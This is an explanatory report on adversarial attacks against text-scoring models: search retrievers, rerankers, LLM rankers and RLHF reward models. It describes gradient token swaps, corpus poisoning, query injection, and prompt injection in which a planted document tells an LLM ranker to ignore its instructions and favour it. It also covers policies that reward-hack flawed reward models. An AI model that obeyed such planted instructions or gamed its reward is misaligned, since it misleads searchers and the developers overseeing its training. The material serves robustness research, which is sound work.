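# Adversarial attacks on LLM rankers and reward models

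## Models that score text, and who tries to fool them

A text-scoring model rates how good a piece of text is for some purpose. Search engines use such models to decide which pages best answer a query, and AI developers use them to grade a chatbot's answers during training. Most of these models are language models or closely related to them, and they make mistakes that a human reader would not. For example, changing some of the words in an irrelevant page can make it rank above a relevant one.

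An adversarial attack on a text-scoring model is an attempt to make it score a text wrongly. Research on attacks against search models developed mostly separately from research on attacks against reward models, which grade answers in training. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, argue for studying them together because all these models score texts so that a larger system can choose between them. A general language model prompted to compare texts does the same job, though it answers in words.

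### Scores for search

Running a large model over millions of pages for every query would take too much computation, so search engines work in stages. The first stage is the retriever, which picks perhaps a hundred candidates from the whole collection. Older retrievers count overlapping words, and the best known of these, BM25, is still the usual baseline. A dense retriever turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places the text as a point in space. The score, which ranges from −1 to 1, is the cosine of the angle between the query's embedding and the document's. This method is fast because the engine can compute the document embeddings before any query arrives, but the retriever never processes the query and the document together.

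The second stage is the reranker. A pointwise reranker takes the query and one candidate and returns a relevance score. Tamber and colleagues built theirs from Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model. They replaced the layer that normally predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, then trained the model on queries with known good and bad passages. Ebrahimi, Mirrokni and colleagues (2026) write in *A Comparative Reproducibility Study of Jev and Leading Reranking Models* that trained rerankers remain the standard in production because they are cheap to run.

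The alternative is to prompt a general language model to do the ranking, without further training. A model used this way is called an LLM ranker, and there are four common formats for the prompt.

| Format | One call takes in | One call returns | Calls for 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | the query and one document | a grade, or a probability of "relevant" | 100 |
| Pairwise | the query and two documents | the more relevant of the two | 4,950 to compare every pair once |
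| Setwise | the query and a small set of documents | the most relevant one in the set | about 123 to find the top ten, using sets of three |
| Listwise | the query and a list of documents | the list in a new order | 9, using overlapping windows of 20 |

In the pointwise format, the score usually comes from the model's probabilities, not its written answer. *Leveraging Reference Documents for Zero-Shot Ranking via Large Language Models* (2025) calculates it by dividing the likelihood of "yes" by the sum of the likelihoods of "yes" and "no". Many commercial models do not expose these likelihoods (Yin, Wang and colleagues, *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, 2026), which is one reason for the other formats.

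Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023) gave another reason for pairwise prompting in *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*. They argued that off-the-shelf models handle pointwise and listwise prompts badly, and that choosing between two documents is easier for them. However, the number of calls grows with the square of the number of candidates. Zhuang, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *A Setwise Approach for Effective and Highly Efficient Zero-shot Ranking*, proposed the setwise format, in which the model picks the best of a handful of documents and an ordinary sorting algorithm uses these picks to build a ranking. Listwise prompts need the fewest calls, but models handle long lists poorly, so implementations slide a window along the candidates.

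Ranking text with LLMs is slow. In *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that setwise ranking took an average of 24 seconds per query on a single high-end GPU to identify only the top ten results.

The format also affects security. The attacker's document is the only document in a pointwise prompt, but the other three formats place it alongside its competitors, so an instruction hidden in it can control the whole comparison.

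The ranked list goes either to a person or into retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a language model writes an answer from the retrieved documents in its prompt. Usually only the top few documents fit, so moving up a few places can determine whether a document influences the answer.

### Scores for training

AI developers use models to score text because there is too much of it for people to grade. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to those choices. They then train the policy, the model that writes the responses, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

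A scalar reward model takes in the whole conversation, ending with the response, and returns one number. Mechanically, it is a pointwise reranker with a prompt in place of the query. A generative reward model, also called an LLM judge, keeps its ordinary output layer and writes a verdict, which software converts into a reward. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge as a function that takes the texts under evaluation and a context of instructions, criteria and examples, and returns a score, a ranking or a selection. The judge works pointwise when given one text and pairwise when given two, so an LLM judge and an LLM ranker are the same device with different material in the prompt.

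Reward models can also be used without changing the policy. In best-of-n selection, a system draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. LLM judges can also check answers in reinforcement learning on problems with known results, such as mathematics problems. The judge receives the reference answer and only has to decide whether the policy's answer matches it.

### What the training data pins down

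The usual way to fit a scalar reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. If response A has score a and response B has score b, the model's predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

and the training loss for each human comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the response the person actually chose.

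If A scores 5 and B scores 3, the formula converts the difference of 2 into an 88% chance that a person prefers A. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.13 and training changes little, but if the annotator chose B, the loss is 2.13 and training pushes the scores strongly towards the opposite order. With equal scores, the prediction is 50% and the loss is 0.69 for either choice.

Scores of 105 and 103 would have given exactly the same results, because only the difference enters the formula. Search models learn in much the same way. Tamber and colleagues trained their retriever and reranker with a version of this loss that compares one relevant passage with seven irrelevant ones. For the retriever, they first divided the cosine similarities by 0.01, so a gap of 0.02 in similarity has the same effect as a gap of 2 in reward.

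The loss therefore constrains only the relative scores of texts in the training comparisons. Yet the network returns a number for any input, including random words and answers in a style that no annotator ever read. It may well score such inputs low, because what it learned from ordinary text partly carries over, but the loss does not guarantee this or limit how high a text unlike the training examples can score. A fixed scale, such as cosine similarity with its maximum of 1 or a judge's rating from 0 to 3, helps little, because an irrelevant page only has to score slightly higher than the best legitimate page to outrank it.

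### The outside author and the policy

Two quite different adversaries look for these weak spots.

One kind of attacker is an outside author who wants their text to rank highly, such as a seller, a propagandist, or a firm that promises its clients better search rankings. Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe such attackers in *The Ranking Blind Spot* as content providers seeking exposure. They control one or a few documents and usually learn only where those documents rank. Security researchers call this black-box access, meaning that the attacker sees only the model's outputs. An attacker with white-box access also has the weights and gradients.

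Experiments often give the attacker more knowledge or access than a real author would have. Qian and colleagues tested two attacks, only one of which assumes some knowledge of how the ranker works. To measure damage to whole rankings, Yin and colleagues planted their text in every irrelevant candidate. An attacker would have to know which candidates are irrelevant and be able to edit them all, which Yin and colleagues concede is unlikely in practice.

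The other adversary is the policy being trained, though it has no intent to fool the reward model. Training makes high-scoring responses more probable, so where an error in the reward model is easier to reach than a better answer, training tends to lead the policy to the error. The policy also makes many attempts. In the RLHF runs of Tamber and colleagues, an academic experiment with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, each update used 128 prompts with four responses each, and a run had roughly 640 updates. That is about 330,000 scored responses within a day or two of computing. The policy receives a numerical score for every response, while an outside author sees only a position in a ranked list, perhaps after a long wait.

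Their training method also subtracts the average reward of the four responses to a prompt from each response's reward. To benefit from fooling the reward model, a response therefore only has to score above that average, whatever its absolute score.

An AI developer also has more control than a search company, which cannot choose who publishes web pages. The developer owns both the policy and the reward model, and can read the responses, stop the run or train a better reward model. But the developer may not notice a problem in time, and the longer a policy optimises against a flawed reward, the more of its apparent progress can come from the flaws.

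### An attack as an ordering error

Tamber and colleagues count an attack by either adversary as successful when a worse text outscores a better one. In search, this means that an irrelevant passage outscores a relevant one. For reward models, it means that a response people rejected outscores one they chose.

This definition is useful because it avoids having to decide what counts as harmful, which research on chat models must do. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compares eight common evaluators on the same 520 responses that Llama-3-8B, an open chat model, gave under attack. One evaluator counted 1.9% of the attacks as successful, another counted 7.7%, and a human annotator counted 5.0%. Some evaluators counted any response that was not a refusal as a success, while others required output that could plausibly do damage.

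Identifying an ordering error requires a reliable order to compare against, which comes from human labels that contain mistakes of their own. To separate the effects of attacks from errors the models already made, Tamber and colleagues excluded every test prompt on which any of their reward models already preferred a rejected response.

Not every study keeps to the definition. Qian and colleagues start from the document the ranker did not prefer and count a success when the ranker switches to it after the manipulation. If the ranker's first choice was wrong, the switch may improve the ranking.

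### Four kinds of attack

A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained model do something it was trained to refuse. The attacker is normally the person typing, and their aim is to bypass the refusal.

Prompt injection puts instructions in text that the model should treat as data. For example, a web page might contain a sentence telling the ranker to put that page first. The attack succeeds only if the model follows the instruction, so it does not work on dense retrievers, which do not follow instructions.

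In content injection, the attacker adds text that gives the model no instruction. This can be unrelated text, such as an advertisement in the middle of a useful passage, or the query itself, copied into a page about something else. The attack succeeds if the score stays the same or rises. For inserted sentences, Tamber and colleagues compare a good passage with a copy spoiled by the insertion and count a success when the model wrongly scores the copy higher.

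In reward hacking, a policy earns high reward through an error in the reward rather than through better responses. The term describes the outcome and covers any method the policy happens to learn in training, including producing text that would count as a prompt injection if a person had written it.

Papers on ranking often fail to distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injection. Yin and colleagues, for example, refer to instructions hidden in documents as "jailbreak prompt attacks" on LLM rankers. The attacks in their experiments don't have to overcome a refusal, so prompt injection is the more accurate name.

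### Measuring success, and why the numbers do not line up

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet a study's own definition of success. It describes what happened to the attacked texts but gives little information about the search results as a whole.

Researchers use nDCG@10 to measure how well a model ranks documents. Human assessors grade each document for relevance, often from 0 to 3. Each document in the top ten contributes its grade divided by the base-2 logarithm of one more than its position, so a grade-3 document adds 3 points in first place, 1.9 in second, 0.9 in tenth and nothing in eleventh. The score is the total divided by the total for the best possible ordering, so it ranges from 0 to 1. On a standard set of web queries from 2019, Ebrahimi and colleagues measured 0.497 for BM25, 0.732 for a small trained reranker and 0.748 for OpenAI's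 GPT-4o-mini prompted to grade documents one at a time.

A higher attack success rate doesn't always mean a larger drop in nDCG@10. Among the collections that Yin and colleagues tested, DBpedia, a set of short encyclopedia entries, had the highest attack success rates, yet its nDCG@10 fell less than that of the 2019 web queries. Swapping one irrelevant document for another counts as a successful attack but doesn't make the results worse for the searcher.

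A third measure, the false positive rate, is the share of negative cases that a system wrongly marks as positive. For an LLM judge that checks answers, it is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts. For a filter that detects manipulated pages, it is the share of unmanipulated pages it flags. Even a low rate can be a problem when manipulated pages are rare. If one page in a thousand is manipulated and the filter flags 1% of the others, it raises about ten false alarms for every manipulated page.

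Attack success rates from different studies usually aren't comparable, partly because "ranked first" can mean first of two documents in a pairwise test, first of four in a setwise test, or first among the 8.8 million passages that Tamber and colleagues used for their retriever.

The success of an attack also depends on how much effort the attacker puts in. Tamber and colleagues attacked one retriever with simple edits such as swapped letters and repeated words. The success rate rose from 72% with a modest search for the best edits to 99.7% with a larger one.

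Repeated tries have a similar effect. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published claim that one jailbreak method, with a success rate of 89%, beat another with a rate of 31%. The first method generated 392 responses to each harmful request and kept the most promising, while the second generated only one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

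Yin and colleagues, like Qian and colleagues before them, calculate the attack success rate only over cases in which the ranker gave a valid output. In one listwise test of Llama-3.3-70B, 1,595 attacks succeeded out of 2,919 valid outputs, a rate of 55%. Over all 4,096 attempts, the rate would have been 39%.

Where a judge decides what succeeded, its errors leak into the result too. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured rate as

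measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is its false positive rate. In their example two systems are equally vulnerable, with a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Because it makes different kinds of error on each, one system shows a rate of 60% and the other 46%.

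## Editing or inserting text to raise a trained model's score

A dense retriever, a pointwise reranker or a scalar reward model returns only a score, so an attacker doesn't need to give it instructions. They can edit the text or add to it until the score rises. The attacks differ mainly in how much access to the model they need and whether the result still reads like human writing.

### Swapping tokens with the gradient

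Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into its own embedding before processing it. An attacker who wants to replace one token in a 50-token passage, using a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, has about 1.5 million possible swaps. Trying them all would mean running the model once for each swap.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, introduced a shortcut for attackers with white-box access. They ran the model forwards once to get its output and backwards once to get the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each number in the input changes. For a scoring model, the estimated effect of a swap is

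predicted change in score = gradient · (new embedding − old embedding)

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. The gradient at some token is (0.5, −1.0), the token's embedding is (0.2, 0.4), and a replacement's embedding is (0.6, −0.2). The swap changes the embedding by (0.4, −0.6), so the predicted rise in the score is 0.5 × 0.4 + (−1.0) × (−0.6) = 0.8. One matrix multiplication gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary.

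The formula assumes that the score changes at a constant rate between the old embedding and the new one. This is reasonable for tiny changes, but replacing a word changes the embedding a lot, so a swap predicted to raise the score by 0.8 might raise it by only 0.3 or even lower it. Tamber and colleagues therefore used the gradient only to propose swaps, then ran the model on each edited text and kept the ones with the highest actual scores.

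Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues first tested HotFlip on a classifier that read news stories letter by letter. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories, even counting only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence. It did much less well against a classifier that read film reviews word by word. When the researchers allowed only word swaps likely to preserve the meaning, one or two swaps worked on just 2% of the reviews. But someone who only wants a worthless passage to rank highly can ignore that restriction.

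### Poisoning a search collection

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, used HotFlip to attack dense retrievers through corpus poisoning, which means adding adversarial passages to the collection. They designed these new passages to turn up for as many queries as possible, including queries they had never seen, rather than promoting an existing page for one query.

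Zhong and colleagues began with a random 50-token passage and a set of training queries, then swapped tokens over 5,000 steps to raise the passage's average similarity to those queries. These retrievers score a passage by the dot product of its embedding with the query's, so its average score over many queries equals its score against the average query embedding. In effect, the attack moves the passage's embedding towards that average. To cover a wider range of queries, they grouped similar queries and made one passage for each group.

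An attack succeeded on a query if at least one planted passage appeared in the top 20 results. Against Contriever, a retriever trained on raw text without labelled search data, a single passage succeeded on 84% of the test queries from Natural Questions, a standard question-answering collection. Against a version of Contriever trained further on search data, one passage succeeded on only 0.5% of queries, but 50 passages succeeded on 81%. With 500 passages planted in a collection of 2.6 million, the attack succeeded on at least half of the queries against every dense retriever in the comparison.

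The passages also worked on subjects outside the data used to build them. Fifty passages built from Natural Questions worked against Contriever on 94% of queries about finance. But they almost never worked against other models. Fewer than 0.5% of attacks carried over even between the two versions of Contriever, and none worked against BM25. The attacker therefore needs the weights of the exact retriever in use, which is plausible if the search system runs a publicly available model and unlikely otherwise.

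The optimised passages were mostly gibberish, so an attacker gains less from people seeing them. Zhong and colleagues got around this by fixing a conspiracy slogan at the start of each passage and optimising only the rest. Ten such passages still reached the top 20 for 60% of queries. Gibberish is also easier to filter out, for example by its perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. But this defence may not last, because *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) describes an attack whose passages are still nonsense but have a perplexity closer to that of natural text.

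### Edits that need only the score

An attacker without the model's weights can still try edits and check which ones raise the score. Tamber and colleagues tested two such methods alongside HotFlip.

The simpler method randomly inserts, deletes or swaps characters, and duplicates, deletes or swaps words. The other method uses a masked language model, which is trained to fill in blanks. The attacker hides a word, uses the model to generate likely replacements, and scores the text with each one in place. Because the replacements fit the surrounding words, the edited text tends to be more readable than the output of HotFlip or random edits, though after a hundred swaps it may still make little sense.

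One edit is rarely enough, and the best first edit doesn't always lead to the best combination. All three attacks therefore use beam search, which develops several versions of the text in parallel. At each step, Tamber and colleagues made 16 variants of each of 16 versions, scored all 256, and kept the best 16, up to eight of which could be versions from the previous step. The search stopped when the attack succeeded or after 512 steps.

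The attacks targeted three models that had no special training against manipulation: a small BERT-type retriever, the Qwen3-0.6B reranker described earlier, and a reward model based on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The search tests used web queries from 2019 and 2020, with edits to three passages per query that human assessors had graded as irrelevant. Each edited passage had to rank first, against 8.8 million passages for the retriever and 100 candidates for the reranker. The reward model test used 100 prompts, each with one good response and three rejected ones. Each rejected response was edited and had to outscore the good one.

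They also tested insertions, which don't involve a search for the best edit. The table gives success rates, with the average number of steps in brackets.

| Attack | Access needed | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip swaps | weights | 100% (16) | 97.9% (62) | 95.3% (94) |
| Masked-model swaps | scores | 100% (34) | 93.8% (88) | 99.3% (49) |
| Random character and word edits | scores | 99.7% (63) | 94.2% (122) | 93.3% (98) |
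| Inserting an unrelated sentence | none | 31.2% | 21.1% | 2.3% |
| Inserting the query | the query | 4.3% | 3.1% | not tested |

Surprisingly, replacements suggested by a masked language model worked better against the reward model than HotFlip, even though the method had no access to the gradient. This matters for RLHF because a policy also produces likely-sounding text and learns only from the reward model's scores.

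### Reading a success rate of 100%

These figures show that high-scoring bad texts exist close to almost any starting text and that an extensive search will find them, but not that an ordinary web author could run such a search. A full search scores 131,072 versions of one text. The average HotFlip attack on the retriever took 16 steps and scored about 4,000 versions, and the average masked-model attack on the reward model scored about 12,000. The "black-box" attacks also use the exact score of every version, which a web author rarely has.

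A policy in RLHF receives exact scores, but it spreads its attempts over many prompts and can't search for thousands of steps on one response. However, what it learns from one prompt can carry over to others.

The averages may also overstate how many steps successful attacks took, because Tamber and colleagues recorded every failed attack as taking 512 steps. If the averages include those failures, as their description suggests, successful HotFlip attacks against the reward model took about 73 steps, not 94, and successful masked-model attacks took about 45. The masked-model attacks still took fewer steps, but by a smaller margin.

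We also can't tell from these numbers which type of model is weakest, because the texts, models and training data all differed. The retriever needed the fewest HotFlip steps, even though its attacker had to beat 8.8 million passages and the reward model's attacker had to beat only one response. But chatbot responses are often much longer than search passages, so a single swap may have less influence on them.

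The choice of prompts probably made the reward model look stronger than it is. Excluding prompts that any of the reward models already got wrong also removed many where the scores were close and a small increase would be enough for an attack to succeed.

The researchers labelled the texts as irrelevant or rejected before editing them, but hundreds of edits can change what a text says, so some of the higher scores may be deserved. In one example, a prompt asks for a guide to building a generator of racial slurs. The rejected response provides one, and the good response refuses. After 195 masked-model swaps, the rejected response scored higher, but its edited section then included a statement that generating racist content was illegal. For the same example, HotFlip took 371 swaps and random editing took 4,295 edits, far more than the 512 steps allowed in the main experiment.

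Better reward models may be harder to attack, but size alone doesn't protect them. Tamber and colleagues ran the same attacks on three Skywork reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs. HotFlip succeeded on 86% of cases for the 1-billion-parameter model, 68% for the 3-billion model and 88% for the 8-billion model. The 3-billion model was much more resistant than Tamber and colleagues' own reward model of the same size, with attacks taking an average of 308 steps compared with 94. Skywork's larger training set might explain this, though the two models probably differ in other ways.

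### Adding the words that a model looks for

Inserting text takes much less computation than searching for edits, and it can work without any access to the model. Early search engines were vulnerable to keyword stuffing, in which website owners filled their pages with popular search terms, and trained language models are vulnerable to similar tactics.

*Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2024) studies monoT5, a widely used family of rerankers. MonoT5 reads a prompt containing the query, the document and the label "Relevant:", and its score is the probability that the next word is "true". Parry and colleagues suspected that a document containing words from the prompt would score higher. The attacker needs to know the prompt but not the weights or the query, so an author could use the same edited page for every search. Parry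 and colleagues call this prompt injection, but the added words don't tell the model to do anything, so this report classes it as content injection.

The attack worked on some sizes of monoT5. Repeating the prompt's relevance label five times at the start of a document lifted it by an average of 64 places in the base model's ranking of 1,000 candidates for the 2019 queries, and raised it in 78% of cases. In the large model, the average gain was 15 places. In the 3-billion-parameter model, even the best placement of the label lowered documents by about four places on average, but adding the word "important" lifted them by 42 places.

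The reason the attack works is less clear. Adding "false" generally worked better than adding "true", which is evidence against the theory that the model repeats a favourable verdict it finds in the document. Phrases containing the word "information", which Parry and colleagues had included only for comparison, raised documents by up to 111 places in the smallest model. The rerankers seem to have learned to give higher scores to documents containing certain words, and this has little to do with the verdict those words express.

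The practical effect is also small, because moving a document from 500th to 436th place makes no difference to a searcher, and documents that already ranked highly moved less.

### Pasting in a query or an advertisement

In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) tested two forms of content injection on five retrievers, four rerankers and two LLM judges. Query injection tries to raise the score of an irrelevant passage, while sentence injection puts an unrelated or harmful sentence in a relevant passage so that readers will see it.

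The table shows how often one of the larger retrievers and one of the larger rerankers ranked the altered passage first, and how often they ranked it in the top five. The retriever ranked the passage against the whole collection, and the reranker ranked it against 100 candidates from BM25.

| Inserted text | Passage | BGE-large retriever: first / top five | MonoT5-large reranker: first / top five |
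|---|---|---|---|
| Query, once at the start | random | 0% / 1% | 5% / 26% |
| Query, three times at the start | random | 12% / 34% | 27% / 57% |
| Query, three times at the start | scrambled words | 39% / 73% | 39% / 73% |
| Query, once at the start | already ranked fifth | 55% / 100% | 71% / 100% |
| Unrelated sentence, at the end | ranked at the top | 11% / 76% | 1% / 88% |

The fourth row is probably the most important for real search engines. Pasting the query once into a decent passage often moves that passage to first place, though this rarely works with a random passage. Most people trying to improve their search rankings already have pages that are at least somewhat relevant, so they need only guess the query to use this attack.

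Scrambled words did better than real passages about an unrelated topic. Tamber and Lin suggest that this is because meaningless text has no topic to compete with the query. This fits how these models learn, since their training data includes many irrelevant passages but few lists of random words.

Results depended heavily on the type of query. On ordinary web queries, adding one copy of the query to a random passage put that passage first in MonoT5-large's ranking less than 5% of the time. On Climate-FEVER, whose queries are claims about climate change, it did so 99% of the time. This may be because pasting a claim into a passage makes the passage state that claim, while pasting in a question doesn't answer it.

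Injecting a sentence rarely raised a passage's rank, but often lowered it only slightly. Most passages stayed in the top five when an unrelated sentence was added at the end. The models did not penalise hateful sentences more than random ones. BGE-large's top passages stayed first 19% of the time with a hateful sentence at the start, compared with 9% for a random one. Tamber and Lin caution that differences in sentence length might explain the gap.

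LLM judges had the opposite weakness to the retrievers and rerankers. Pasting the query into a random passage almost never fooled GPT-4o. But when a relevant passage began with an unrelated sentence, GPT-4o still gave it the top grade, "perfectly relevant", 53% of the time. Whether that is a mistake is debatable, because the passage still contains the answer. A searcher might not mind an unrelated sentence, but would mind if it were abusive or a scam.

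This ambiguity may explain why Tamber and colleagues later counted an attack as successful only if the added sentence raised the score, a result that is hard to defend under any view of relevance. Unrelated sentences met that standard 31% of the time on their retriever. But even a tiny rise counts, and it may not change the ranking. An advertiser also doesn't need the score to rise, as long as the page stays near the top. The 31% therefore measures how often the model makes this error, and is weak evidence of how often an advertisement would reach readers.

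This figure also can't be compared with the 4.3% for query injection, where success meant an irrelevant passage reaching first place. Both figures are averages over insertions not chosen for their effect, so an attacker who tested a hundred sentences and kept the best would do better.

### Fluent sentences written for the purpose

Pasted queries are easy to spot, and optimised tokens are often gibberish. A language model can avoid both problems by writing a natural sentence that connects the page to the query. In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) used a method called CRAFT to train models to write such sentences. The attacker sees only the order of the results and adds text to a page without changing what is already there.

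The training has three stages. First, a general language model takes the query, the page and the top five results, and generates sentences to add. The attacker inserts each sentence at different points in the page and checks the page's new rank. If no version reaches the top ten, the attacker gives the model its best attempts and has it try again, up to five times. The sentence must not contain or directly answer the query, but it must include at least five key terms from the query and the top results, or close equivalents. Second, the attacker trains another language model to imitate the most successful sentences. Third, the attacker trains that model on pairs of its own sentences, in which one got the page into the top ten and the other just missed.

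Bigdeli and colleagues tested the stronger of their two models on pages ranked 51st to 100th and on pages at the bottom of a list of 1,000. Adding about 20 tokens moved 45% of the first group and 22% of the second into the top ten. The best earlier methods moved 44% and 12%, so the extra training helped mainly with the bottom pages.

The attack success rate is far less informative because it counts any improvement in rank. CRAFT scored over 99% on both groups. PRADA, an older method that replaces words with synonyms, scored 60% on the middling pages but brought only 1.2% of them into the top ten.

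The top-ten figures may understate what CRAFT can do, because 125 of the 200 test queries were ones where the first stage had failed to produce a strong enough example. Such queries made up only an eighth of the original pool. On the standard web queries from 2019, which were not selected this way, CRAFT brought 80% of middling pages into the top ten.

The attack needs more access than Bigdeli and colleagues suggest. In their experiments, the trained model wrote several sentences for each page, and they tried these in different positions and used the ranker to choose the best result, although they write that the trained model needs no further contact with the ranker. A real attacker could use a public ranker for this step instead, if the results carry over to the target.

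CRAFT's edits carry over quite well to other models. Bigdeli and colleagues trained CRAFT against MiniLM, a small reranker, then tested the altered pages on other models. The share of mid-ranked pages reaching the top ten was 43% for two similar rerankers, 28% for an embedding model, and 19% for RankZephyr, a listwise reranker built on a 7-billion-parameter language model. RankZephyr put only 6% of pages from the bottom of the list in the top ten. By contrast, the token strings of Zhong and colleagues failed on almost every model except the one they were made for.

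Part of the reason may be that gibberish that raises one model's score exploits a quirk of that model, whereas a fluent sentence full of the right terms does make a page look more relevant, so any model that judges relevance by topic will respond to it. The attack is also harder to defend against because honest authors write such sentences too.

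## Instructions hidden in documents and the LLM rankers that follow them

A trained reranker can only score documents, but an LLM ranker takes its task from a prompt in ordinary English and could do many other tasks just as easily. An attacker can therefore put instructions in a document. If the model follows them, the attacker doesn't have to search for high-scoring words or write a plausible sentence about the query.

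### Why a document can give orders

The pairwise prompt that Qian and colleagues attacked starts with the query and asks which of two passages is more relevant. The passages follow, labelled A and B and enclosed in quotation marks, and the last line asks for the answer. Software fills in the query and passages and sends everything to the model as one string. Only the labels and quotation marks separate the search company's instructions from the text of a third-party web page, and an attacker can put the same labels and quotation marks in that page.

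Listwise prompts can have more structure, but this doesn't help much against hidden instructions. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026), a study of whether attacks survive retrieval, uses the RankGPT format, which presents ranking as a conversation. Each passage is a separate user message, and a scripted reply acknowledges it. The request to rank them is also a user message, so a passage has the same standing as the task.

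Qian and colleagues attribute the problem to two weaknesses: models fail to tell the document from the instructions ("boundary confusion"), and they fail to stick to the original criteria when instructions conflict ("priority confusion"). Their experiments record only which document the model chose, so they can't show which weakness was responsible.

### Replacing the task or redefining relevance

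Both of their attacks add a short block of text to a document, containing a distinctive marker and some instructions.

Decision objective hijacking (here, the objective attack) replaces the ranking task with a different one. The added text tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and report which passage contains the marker. Decision criteria hijacking (here, the criteria attack) keeps the ranking task but changes what counts as relevant, telling the model to treat the marked passage as the most relevant whatever it contains.

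One example uses the query "what types of food can you cook sous vide". Sous vide means cooking sealed food in a warm water bath. A competent ranker picks Passage A, which lists meat, fish, vegetables, eggs and fruit, over Passage B, which describes the technique and the invention of a kitchen tool but hardly mentions any foods.

The attacker then adds the objective attack to the end of passage B. The added text includes a closing quotation mark, so the instructions after it appear to be outside the passage, just before the prompt's final line. The prompt now contains two tasks, judging relevance and finding a marker, and the second is much easier. If the model does the easier task, it outputs B. The software receives a valid answer in the expected format and moves passage B above passage A, with no sign that anything went wrong.

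The marker also works whether the search system labels the attacker's page A or B, which the attacker can't know. But the objective attack has to specify the form of the answer, so it works best when the attacker has guessed the ranking format. The criteria attack doesn't mention the format, so it is the more realistic threat.

### The replication

Yin and colleagues repeated and extended these experiments in a paper for SIGIR 2026, a leading conference on search. They used the web queries from 2019 and 2020 and four specialised collections from BEIR, a standard set of retrieval tests. They tested models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, as well as OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, whose size is not public.

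Each combination of model, ranking format, attack and collection had 4,096 test cases. Pairwise cases had two documents, and setwise and listwise cases had four, with different relevance grades. The model first ranked the documents without an attack. As in the original study, the attack was then added to a document the model had not ranked first, and it succeeded if that document moved to first place.

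In the pairwise and setwise formats, the results differed from the originals by less than 6 percentage points on average. The listwise version of the objective attack contained an error that caused invalid outputs. Yin and colleagues corrected this version after consulting Qian and colleagues, but left it out of most later comparisons because its wording no longer matched the other versions.

The table shows success rates on the 2019 queries with the attack at the end of the document.

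| Model (parameters) | Pairwise, objective | Pairwise, criteria | Setwise, objective | Setwise, criteria | Listwise, criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (0.6B) | 99.9% | 75.3% | 75.5% | 36.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3 (1.7B) | 99.6% | 3.3% | 73.0% | 70.6% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 95.7% | 8.0% | 87.2% | 83.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3 (14B) | 90.0% | 98.2% | 88.9% | 96.7% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 95.9% | 95.4% | 90.0% | 96.3% | 97.2% |
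| Gemma 3 (1B) | 15.6% | 3.9% | 8.2% | 0.4% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 61.2% | 38.2% | 56.0% | 39.0% | 29.8% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 95.5% | 91.6% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 99.1% | 71.0% | 94.9% | 90.5% | 99.4% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.0% | 100% | 97.5% | 100% | 99.8% |

Listwise ranking was the least vulnerable format on average, partly because attacks succeeded less often against small models. It would give little protection to a search company using a capable model. The criteria attack succeeded at least 92% of the time in the listwise format against GPT-4.1-mini and every model in the table with 12 billion parameters or more.

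The table also shows why testing a ranker against a single attack is not enough. In pairwise ranking, the criteria attack succeeded against Qwen3-1.7B only 3.3% of the time, but the objective attack succeeded on nearly every attempt.

### Larger models are usually easier to hijack

Qian and colleagues concluded that more capable models are more vulnerable, and the replication mostly supports this. In the Gemma 3 family, attack success rates rise steeply between 1 and 12 billion parameters. An obvious explanation is that the attack relies on the model following instructions well, which also makes a model useful as a ranker.

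The low rates for Gemma-3-1B shouldn't count as robustness, because the model ranked documents poorly even without an attack. Its nDCG@10 was 0.233, far below the 0.506 of BM25, which supplied its candidates. It also often failed to give a valid answer.

Vulnerability varies less regularly with model size in the Qwen3 family. In pairwise ranking, the smallest model was more vulnerable to the objective attack than any of the larger ones. The criteria attack's success rate fell from 75% at 0.6 billion parameters to 3% at 1.7 billion, then rose to 98% at 14 billion. Yin and colleagues don't explain the reversal. Perhaps the smallest model can recognize a marker but is too weak to keep to the harder task of judging relevance, though that doesn't explain why Qwen3-1.7B resists only one of the attacks.

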